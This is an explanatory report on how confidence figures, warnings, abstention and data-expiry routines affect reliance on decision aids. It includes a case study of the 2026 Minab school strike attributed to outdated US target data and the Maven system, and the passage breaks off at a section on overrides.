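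The best early evidence for showing a warning comes from *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icy conditions. Ice on an aircraft's tail can require roughly the opposite response to ice on its wings, so bad advice can be dangerous. Nine pilots had no computer aid, nine had one that described the problem, and nine had one that recommended an action. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than those without one, especially if the aid recommended an action.

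McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, then tested whether pilots could use such an aid more selectively. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The researchers told half of them only how reliable the aid was overall, and gave the other half a continually updated figure for its confidence. Pilots with the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

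*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) found similar benefits among members of the public. In the study, 272 people predicted whether various Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some of these saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and others saw how often it had been right about similar people. Both helped people judge when to trust the model, though its record on similar people seemed to help slightly more. The test was fair because the researchers made the figures misleadingly high for half of the model's mistakes.

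Language models can express doubt in words instead. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." can reduce over-reliance when people are looking up information. This helps only if the model expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. In the test of questions about news events, Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence barely separated its correct answers from its mistakes, so a user who followed it closely would have gained very little.

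A confidence figure is particularly misleading when it doesn't reflect the age of the model's data. The icing aid updated its confidence during the flight, whereas Behzad and colleagues' model was trained on incomes from 2018. Suppose someone uses that model in 2026 to predict the pay of a man whose job paid $75,000 in 2018. If pay in that job has risen by 4% a year, he now earns about $103,000. The model will still predict that he earns less than $80,000, with the same confidence as before. The accuracy figure for similar people will also be unchanged, because it was calculated from 2018 data. The developers could reveal the problem by recalculating that figure from recent cases.

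Software could correct a confidence figure for age by multiplying it by the chance that the facts still hold, as with an entry in the register of vacant buildings. If a tool is 90% confident and there is an 80% chance that the facts haven't changed, the advice has a 72% chance of being right, assuming that it is wrong whenever they have changed. A screen that shows "90% confident" beside "data three years old" leaves the user to do this calculation, and she probably doesn't know how often such facts change. It would be better to show her the 72%. Otherwise, the more carefully she follows the confidence figure, the more she will rely on old data that the model treats as certain.

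### Warnings about unusual cases

Some people adjust a model's predictions by similar amounts whether a case is ordinary or unusual, much as the baker gave an algorithm's forecasts the same weight every day. For example, a valuer whose model was trained on sales of small houses might add as much to its estimate for a mansion as to its estimate for a small house.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested for this habit in *Warnings and Endorsements*. People who had to adjust predictions for a mix of ordinary and unusual cases ended up, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind.

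The researchers then tested a warning, shown when a case had values unlike those in the model's training data, and an endorsement, shown when its values were typical. The warning reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35%, the endorsement by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

Most systems only warn people when something might be wrong, so a person who sees no warning may not know whether the software checked the case and found it normal or didn't check it at all. Even with both warnings and endorsements, people would probably still have trouble with a mix of cases. If the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment, their predictions would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one kind of case.

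To give such a warning, software has to recognise an unusual case. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) shows why the model's ordinary output isn't enough for this. A model that identifies skin conditions was given photographs of faces and diagnosed every one as a blood-vessel growth. A model for lung sounds was right 78.5% of the time on recordings like those it had learned from, but only 2.1% on recordings from another stethoscope.

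Park and colleagues added a separate program that measured how far each input differed from the training data. In most of their tests, it detected unfamiliar inputs with more than 95% accuracy. They turned its output into a score, and people in their study used the score sensibly, relying on high-scoring results for medical decisions and disregarding low-scoring ones.

This kind of check usually can't detect an old record, although it can detect a new stethoscope. An inspector's ten-year-old note that a building is vacant has the same form as one written this morning, so the software would classify both as typical. The software also needs the inspection date and an estimate of how quickly buildings become occupied.

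### Warnings about AI in general

The easiest warning to add is a general one, such as "AI can make mistakes". *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several versions. Participants pretended to diagnose a fictional disease by classifying 60 pictures of tissue with help from an AI system that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake, then 25 more on their own.

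In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the system was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but emphasising the errors did more to stop people from following wrong advice. In the second part of the task, people who had heard about the errors were also less likely to repeat the system's mistakes when working alone. Earlier studies by Kim and Song found that stating either an error rate or an accuracy rate made people less willing to accept advice, with no difference between the two, so the benefit of stressing errors may depend on the task.

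A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the system's mistakes. But in the third experiment, people who had the warning and the system's help still made more errors than people who worked without the system. The task was easy enough for people to do well alone, which made bad advice especially harmful. Where the model has much more information than its users, people with its help could easily make fewer errors than people working alone.

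The finding that people copy a system's mistakes matters when old data causes those mistakes. If a benefits calculator uses last year's income limit for several months, staff may learn that limit and keep applying it after someone corrects the software. A general warning might make this less likely, but it wouldn't show staff which number was wrong.

### When the system declines to advise

A system can also abstain when its data are too old or incomplete, so the user doesn't have to interpret a label. In the earlier example of 1,000 trips, the route planner could decline to advise on the 100 trips for which its road data were a week old. The driver would then do well on 971 trips instead of 951.

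But abstention might also affect how she treats the advice she does get. On trips with fresh data, the planner is right 99% of the time and she is right 80% of the time, so she loses an average of 0.19 good trips each time she ignores it. If she began to ignore it on about 105 of those 900 trips, she would lose everything she gained from its abstention on the other 100.

In an online experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. People gave their own answer first, saw the AI system's message, and could then change it. They never learned whether they or the system had been right.

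The system advised some participants on every decision, but showed the others "No advice available" on two of decisions 3 to 6. The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. The "experts" were the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly, so they weren't necessarily professionals. The table also shows how mentally demanding people found dealing with the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5.

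| Group | Accepted advice: system always advised | Accepted advice: system sometimes abstained | Mental effort: always advised | Mental effort: sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention made people who considered themselves experts at the task more willing to accept advice. It seemed to make the others slightly less willing, though that drop wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis. The difference between the two groups was significant. People's actual accuracy had no detectable influence on how abstention affected them. When weighted by group size, the two effects almost exactly cancel out, so a company that looked only at the average would conclude that abstention had no effect.

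Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention helped the experts by reducing the effort of comparing each recommendation with their own opinion. That may be part of the reason, but they estimate that less effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with an overall rise of about 15. They also measured effort after people had made all their decisions, so the experiment can't show that less effort caused the greater acceptance.

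The researchers chose at random when the system would abstain, and all the advice it gave to either group was sound. This isolated people's reaction to a system that sometimes gives no advice. But the experiment did not test the main reason for abstaining on old data, which is to remove bad advice. Participants had no wrong recommendations to reject, so the results don't show whether abstention helps people tell good advice from bad.

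The silences were also random, so participants could learn nothing about the decision from them. If a real planner gives no advice only when its road data are old, drivers could learn to be careful on those trips and to trust it more on others, which might make abstention more useful than it was in the experiment. However, the participants had read a carefully tested explanation that the system would advise when its input was likely to help. Without any explanation, a system that sometimes gives no advice might look broken.

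Higher acceptance wasn't always an improvement, either. When someone had already chosen one of the two good options, the system recommended the other, and switching didn't change the quality of the decision. An exploratory analysis found that abstention had a more favorable effect on the accuracy of final answers for experts than for everyone else. But the experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and people who work with a system every day may react differently.

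### Alert fatigue

Any signal that appears too often will lose some of its effect. People tend to pay less attention to alerts the more of them they receive, which is known as alert fatigue. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on medical software in which large numbers of recommendations made clinicians much less likely to accept them. They also describe a study of radiologists who used AI tools. In two of the three departments, the radiologists stopped taking the tools' output into account because they found it too demanding to reconcile with their own judgment.

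False alarms are one cause, and a warning about old data can easily produce too many of them. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which rest on data that are too old to use. An invented example shows the effect of two different rules for when to warn the user:

| Rule | Warnings about the 50 bad cases | Warnings about the 950 good cases | Share of warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
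| Warn if any record is over a day old | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Warn if an important record is past its own expiry date | 35 | 38 | 48% |

The first rule detects more of the bad cases. But if users check only 20% of its warnings, because most turn out to be pointless, they will catch nine bad cases, compared with 21 if they check 60% of the second rule's warnings. To set the second rule, the developer has to know how quickly each kind of fact changes and how much harm a mistake would do.

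Too much good advice may cause fatigue, as false alarms do. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, all the advice was sound, yet experts who received it every time seemed to become less willing to accept it. When their own first answer was wrong, they switched to the recommended one 57% of the time early in the experiment and 41% of the time later. Among experts whose system sometimes abstained, the figure rose slightly, from 61% to 67%. These numbers come from only 182 answers, and the fall from 57% to 41% wasn't quite statistically significant.

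### Making people decide first or pause

Some designs force people to think before they accept advice. The software may ask them for their own answer first, make them wait for the advice, or show it only when they request it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared these three designs with ordinary AI advice and explanations in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work.

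Asking people to decide first could be especially useful when the data might be old, because it gives them a reason to look for current information. A fire crew that has to record its impression of a building before seeing the register is more likely to notice a light in an upstairs window. If the crew saw "vacant" first, it might look less carefully, much as confident predictions led fact-checkers to put in less effort.

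Deciding before seeing the advice is less useful if the person's own information is out of date too. A driver who has committed to a route she remembers from last year may be reluctant to accept a planner's newer one. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, experts whose system always gave advice accepted it only 38% of the time. All the participants answered before they saw any advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first made them less willing to change their answers.

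A compulsory pause also takes time. A one-minute pause on all 1,000 recommendations in the last example would take almost 17 hours in total. Pausing only on the 73 that trigger the second kind of warning would take a little over an hour and still cover 35 of the 50 bad cases. Even then, a pause helps only if the user can find out something new. A firefighter can look through a window in a minute, but a clerk who has a ten-year-old address and no phone number will learn nothing in that time.

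## Old target data and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that US target data still listed the building as military, and that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Two officials gave a similar account in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*.

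The Pentagon hasn't published its findings. President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike, though he also said old intelligence might have led to it. Public information about the cause comes mainly from satellite images, which outsiders can check, and from anonymous officials' accounts, most of which outsiders have no way to verify.

Counts of the dead differ. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites Iranian state media as reporting that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. But the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* says state media gave 168 as the total number of people killed. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) also gives 168 as the total, citing UN and Iranian officials. Some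 reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

### How a base building became a school

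Satellite images showed the change. The CNN report says the building and the base shared one compound in images from 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and identifies a play area in images from 2017. The Times describes a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls in blue and pink. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

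The school was also easy to find without satellite imagery. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, notes that the school's online presence went back years. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

### The entry that didn't change

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. According to the Post, each target has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping its information up to date. The agency responsible for the Minab building was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters in charge of the war, but the Post's source wasn't sure which.

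According to the Times, the DIA coding that reached Centcom still labelled the building a military target, and officers there used the old data to create the strike coordinates. One of the Post's sources said the building was on the list as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. None of the paper's sources described an entry identifying a school.

The old target data may have gone uncorrected partly because few people were checking it. The DIA had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and Iran's navy was a lower priority. The database was also laborious to correct. According to a June *Los Angeles Times* report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

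A long list of old targets will contain some wrong entries even if buildings rarely change use. Suppose that one military building in 1,000 becomes civilian each year. About ten of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years, according to the decay formula given earlier for vacant buildings. The rate is invented, but the example shows how a list could be 99% right and still include several schools or clinics.

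### The 2019 note

According to the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the target database, so the information never reached commanders. A US official later gave the Associated Press a similar account. The official said an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but the finding wasn't shared widely enough between agencies, and the people who developed targets didn't know about it.

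The *Los Angeles Times* also found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the target database. Staff had reviewed the building more than once without updating its entry.

The military therefore had a correct observation from 2019 and an incorrect label from several years earlier, and its targeting process used the label. With a note of the entry's age, a user would have known that the label was old, but not that someone had already corrected it in another system.

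Some of the pictures may also have been newer than the label. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the separate entrance and the play area had been visible for around two years or more. If the date is right, an analyst could have found the mistake in pictures the military already had, but someone would have had to ask whether the building was still part of the base. Albergotti points out that reviewers who didn't compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

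### The warnings and the first day

In July, CNN reported that people had received warnings about the old data before the strike. The Pentagon's software for developing targets had built-in alerts, according to The New Arab's summary of the CNN report, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts hadn't been able to update everything before the attacks began.

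In a second CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that doing so contributed directly to the strike on the school.

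US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. The Post reports that planners had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the last weeks before the war. Three people who knew the vetting process said that older targets may not have gone through it again.

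But analysts can check fixed targets before the first day. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a building's entry with a recent image. Checking 1,000 buildings would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. Proper vetting takes much longer, but a quick comparison could pick out the entries that need it. Buildings also stay where they are, so postponing a strike on one usually does less harm than postponing a strike on a moving target. As with the fire crew, the stakes justify a quick check even when an entry is probably right.

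CNN's sources described warnings about the age of the intelligence. None said that an alert had identified the building as a school. If much of the list was old, many entries would have carried a similar warning, and the one for Minab might not have stood out. Alert fatigue may have contributed, but the reason the sources gave was that commanders wanted to save time.

The difference between a general warning and a specific one also affects who might be legally responsible. Just Security argues that under the rules of the International Criminal Court, which the United States hasn't joined, an out-of-date database is unlikely to make commanders criminally responsible unless someone specifically warned them of the error. It argues that dereliction of duty under US military law is a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that a service member knew, or should have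 known, of a duty to check and neglected it.

### Fewer people looking for civilians

The military also had fewer staff working to prevent civilian deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made deep cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up at the direction of Congress. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the center, told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

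Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a September Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, and that Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

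A fully staffed team might still have missed the school. Bryant said the no-strike list was already known to be out of date when he worked at the office, before the war and at least partly before the cuts. But the team's main task was to look for civilians near a target, so it was more likely than most to ask who was using the building. Bryant told The Intercept that an image and an agency's claim are only a starting point. The person developing a target is supposed to find other intelligence that supports them, and to study the site and the civilians around it as close to the time of the strike as possible.

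### What people expected of Maven

The military uses the Maven Smart System, software made by the US company Palantir, to plan strikes. It combines data from surveillance, sensors and intelligence reports. In public demonstrations described in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user selects a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons available nearby, orders the strike and watches the result.

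When the war began, Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude, which could scan and summarise documents. The Pentagon has since been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported on the plan in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

Early accounts of Maven's role in this war don't fully agree. The Post reported that Maven had suggested targets during the planning, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Times reported that Centcom officers had created the coordinates for the school strike from the DIA's data, and that Claude helped to identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was probably a common human mistake.

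Albergotti's sources went further and blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. They said the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base had probably been on a target list for years. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site hadn't been on one already.

Six months later, Bloomberg's sources gave AI a larger role in the strike. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026) lists the causes they gave as outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. According to Erfan's summary, Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Centcom staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying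 data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officials in March were discussing what caused the wrong label, and all the evidence so far suggests that people caused it by leaving an old entry in place. Bloomberg's sources were also describing why nobody caught the error. Even if Maven handled the data as its designers intended, staff could have relied on it too much by taking the absence of a flag as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Just Security raises a related possibility, that the software passed on the DIA's label and made it look better supported than it was.

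Whether the staff's expectation was reasonable depends on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told them Maven would check. The unpublished report may answer that. Each side has a reason to prefer its own version. Palantir sells the software, while officials who maintained the database or approved the targets would look better if the software had failed.

### Checks left to someone else

The Times reported that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Centcom's officers are supposed to check whatever the agencies send them. In March, people briefed on the inquiry still couldn't say who had failed to verify the data.

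Target vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, was another opportunity to catch the old data. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who worked from the DIA's label would not have discovered that it was wrong. Several approvals can therefore rest on one old entry, and their agreement is then not independent evidence that the entry is correct.

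With so many people involved, each could reasonably believe that checking the data was somebody else's job. The DIA could expect Centcom to verify the data before using it, and Centcom could expect the DIA to have kept it current. Some of Centcom's staff apparently expected Maven to find any problems, but Palantir says this was never its responsibility. It isn't publicly known whether people reasoned this way at each step.

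In a similar case in 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

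### What a better model could have caught

How much a more capable model would have helped depends on the data it could access. The table distinguishes between such a model with only the target database and one that could also see recent images, public maps and the analyst's note.

| Failure | Better model, target database only | Better model with the other sources |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 correction never reached the database | Would have missed it | Could probably have caught it |
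| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Could only have repeated the warning | Might have given a more specific one |
| Each party left the check to another | No help | Helpful only if someone made the check its job and acted on the result |

Even an excellent model working only from the database would have identified the site as a military building beside other military buildings. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data "is your biggest challenge".

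With the other sources, the job might not have needed a very advanced model. Software that matched records by location could have put the 2019 note next to the target entry. The military also had programs that compare satellite images for changes. Albergotti reports that human reviewers normally send a target for this kind of analysis after they notice something odd. It's unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. If the comparison had been run on every fixed target, no one would have needed to notice something odd first.

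Experts quoted by the *Los Angeles Times* suggested automatically checking target data against public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. Such checks would produce false alarms and would miss the schools that don't appear on any map. In Minab, though, the listings, the wall and the playground all indicated that the site was a school.

More specific warnings might also have been harder to dismiss. "This building may be a school" gives a commander a reason to stop that "this intelligence is old" does not, particularly if the second message appears beside hundreds of targets. But according to CNN's sources, people knew the data was old and went ahead. Even with better software, a commander who is short of time may not wait for an answer, so it also matters who has the authority to waive a check.

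### The unpublished report and later changes

The officer who led the investigation submitted an initial report to Centcom in April, according to members of Congress. In July, Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, IBTimes UK reported in *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) that senior officials intended to withhold the report at least until after the 3 November midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

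Other governments and organisations have had to judge the strike without it. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and said the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it didn't consider the report credible. Crust News describes both positions.

Information about the mistake has also spread slowly inside the military. Cohen reports that Centcom shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. By early July the Pentagon also hadn't ordered DIA analysts to carry out the usual full review of the imagery and other intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this review and the two couldn't run at the same time, but another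 of CNN's sources said they could have. If the critics are right, people choosing targets in the summer were again working without a correction that their colleagues already had.

The clearest reported change is a feature that Palantir added to Maven after the strike. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, it re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies or reasons to rule the target out. Some Centcom staff had thought Maven already did something close to this. The feature's value will depend on whether it can access systems like the one that held the 2019 note and whether staff know which checks it has made.

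Since the strike, the Pentagon has come to depend more on Maven. Three weeks after it, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported on a memo that gave the system stable, long-term funding. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Having fewer separate systems could make corrections less likely to get lost between them. But if an old entry does get into Maven, more people will see it and fewer will have another system to check it against.

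Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

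## Routines that keep reliance in line with reliability

An organisation can keep much of its old data from reaching decision-makers by managing its records well, and can find many of the remaining problems by checking later how the advice turned out. The city with the register of vacant buildings mostly needs better records, while the hospital that predicts which patients will return mostly needs to check whether they did.

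### Records that can expire

The register should record each fact's source and the date someone last observed it. If it keeps only one "last updated" date per building, a clerk who corrects a misspelt street name today will make a vacancy last observed ten years ago look recently checked. Copying a record into another system can also reset its date. Staff may type today's date if the form won't let them leave the field blank, so the form should accept "unknown", and the tool should treat any fact with an unknown date as old.

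The city also needs an expiry limit for each use of each fact. By the earlier calculation, a "vacant" entry expires after four months for a fire crew but lasts about 22 years for a firm that delivers leaflets. These limits depend on how quickly empty buildings fill up, which the city can estimate by sending inspectors back. If they return to 200 buildings that were empty a year ago and find six occupied, the best estimate is that 3% fill up each year. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, which puts the fire crew's limit between two months and a year. The city should use the two-month limit until it has inspected more buildings.

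Once an entry passes its expiry limit, the tool should stop advising crews not to search and should prompt a check instead. If it keeps giving that advice and only shows the date in red, many crews will probably use the entry anyway, as the students choosing flats did with their commuting times.

A record that was current when the tool made its recommendation may be out of date when someone acts on it. On Thursday, a crew might go to a fire with a list that an officer printed on Monday. The software should look up the entry again when the crew sets off, which requires a working connection to the source. If the software rereads its own stored copy instead, the check fails without anyone noticing. If it can't reach the source, it should show the crew a notice that the entry hasn't been rechecked.

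A correction to an entry has to reach every system that holds a copy, which didn't happen with the analyst's note about the school in Minab. The city needs a list of those systems and one identifying number per building that all of them use. It also has to recalculate anything that depended on the old entry and replace printed maps. A common failure is that an older copy overwrites the correction the next time two systems exchange data. The city can test for this by changing a dummy entry, timing how long the change takes to appear on a crew's screen, and checking a week later that it is still there.

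Finally, an officer must be able to waive a check in an emergency. The city should name that officer in advance and have them record the reason, the entries covered and when the waiver ends. US bank regulators give similar advice in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). If an urgent need forces a bank to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use. Waivers can become a habit, so the city should count them. If the officer waives nine checks in ten, either the expiry limit is too short or the officer is approving waivers too easily.

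### Monitoring a model for drift

A model's training data can go out of date even when the hospital keeps good records. To detect this, the hospital can start by comparing each input for its new patients with the same input in the training data. If 20% of the training patients had heart failure, it should expect about 100 of 500 new patients to have it. Chance would rarely move that number by more than 20, so 140 would indicate a real change. The hospital should also compare how often each input is missing and how late it arrives, because both were associated with poorer calibration in the systems that Kopanitsa followed.

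These comparisons produce false alarms. A hospital that tests 50 inputs a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get two or three a month on average even if nothing has changed. Many real changes are harmless, such as when the hospital admits more heart-failure patients.

The next step is therefore to test whether a change makes the model less accurate. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes a way to do this before any outcomes are known. The method is to train extra models of the same type as the original. Each must do about as well as the original on the original kind of data, but training also rewards it slightly for giving different answers from the original on the new cases. Disagreeing with the original on every new case counts for less than agreeing with it on one more training case. With ten new cases,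 for example, each disagreement counts 1/11 as much as an agreement.

If the training data clearly determines the right predictions for patients like the new ones, the extra models can't differ from the original on those patients without also making mistakes on the training data. If they can differ freely, the training data fits several different predictions, and the original model's prediction is partly a guess. For comparison, the hospital repeats the procedure with patients from the original period whom it had kept out of training. If the extra models differ from the original on about 11 of 20 new patients but only two of 20 earlier ones, the hospital should doubt the original model's predictions for the new patients. The method detected changes better than existing methods on several kinds of data, particularly when few new cases were available, sometimes only ten.

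However, this test can't detect the effect of the follow-up clinic, which doesn't show in patients' files. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that a change in the inputs is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without knowing the outcomes.

The hospital therefore also has to compare predictions with outcomes, using enough patients to tell model error from chance. If the model predicts that 10% of a group will return and 15 of the next 100 do, the model may still be right, since chance alone would produce 15 or more about 7% of the time. If 60 of the next 400 return, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

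Comparing predicted with actual returns for each group of patients shows which predictions are wrong. After the clinic opens, 104 of 1,000 patients return instead of the predicted 140. The whole error comes from heart-failure patients, of whom 24 return instead of the predicted 60, while the prediction of 80 for everyone else is exactly right. From the total alone, the hospital could mistake this for a moderate error across all patients. It should also compare predicted with actual returns for patients whose inputs are old or missing.

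The hospital's next step depends on the pattern of errors. If the model overestimates every group's risk by a similar amount, a statistician can recalibrate it by rescaling its predictions. That wouldn't help here, because it would make the correct predictions for other patients too low. The hospital could instead stop using the model for heart-failure patients, keep it for the others, and retrain it once enough patients have been through the new clinic. Retraining too early would achieve little. If the new training data covered ten years, with every month weighted equally, and the clinic had been open for only the last three months, the model would still predict a risk of 29.5% for heart-failure patients instead of the true 12%.

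The Federal Reserve guidance also lists adjusting, recalibrating and redeveloping a model as possible responses when its errors persistently exceed limits that the bank has set. The bank should set those limits before it starts using the model, because a manager who has just paid for a model may otherwise keep finding reasons to wait for more data.

### When outcomes are late, missing or changed by the advice

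It takes 30 days to learn whether a patient has returned within 30 days. If the hospital counts returns so far among everyone discharged in the past four weeks, it will miss those still to come. With a true rate of 10% and returns spread evenly over the 30 days, it will see a rate of only about 5% and may conclude that an accurate model is predicting twice the real risk. It should count only patients discharged at least 30 days ago, or compare the returns so far with the number the model would predict by now.

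When an outcome takes years to appear, an early sign can give some warning. The hospital might use returns within seven days as a guide to deaths within three years, provided that the two rose and fell together in past records. But that relationship can change, so the hospital still has to check the deaths themselves once it has those records.

Following the advice can also change the outcome. If nurses visit 100 patients who each have a 30% risk of returning to the hospital, and the visits halve that risk, only about 15 will return. The model will seem to have predicted twice the actual risk, although its estimate was right for what would have happened without the visits. A model retrained on these results might classify such patients as low-risk, and the hospital would then stop the visits that were helping them.

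To avoid this, the hospital should record who received a visit. It can then use similar patients who missed a visit for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a nurse's illness, to estimate the risk without one. If there are too few nurses to visit everyone, choosing by lottery among patients with similar risks would give a better comparison.

Sometimes an organisation sees outcomes only when the advice was to go ahead. A bank learns whether borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it declined would have. Suppose it declines 1,000 applicants because an old model gives each a 20% chance of defaulting. If the economy has improved and their real risk is now 8%, the bank can't learn this from its own records.

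The bank could make small loans to 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random. If four default, each sampled applicant stands for 20, so the best estimate is that 80 of the 1,000 would have defaulted. With only 50 loans the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but even the top of that range is slightly below the model's 20%. In general, each sampled case counts as

1 ÷ its chance of being chosen

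This lets the bank combine a small sample of declined applicants with its full records of those it accepted.

A fire service can check advice not to search buildings labelled vacant by sending inspectors to a random sample of them on ordinary days to see whether the advice would have been right. It can't test advice to search by ignoring it during a fire, because people could be left inside.

### Learning from overrides

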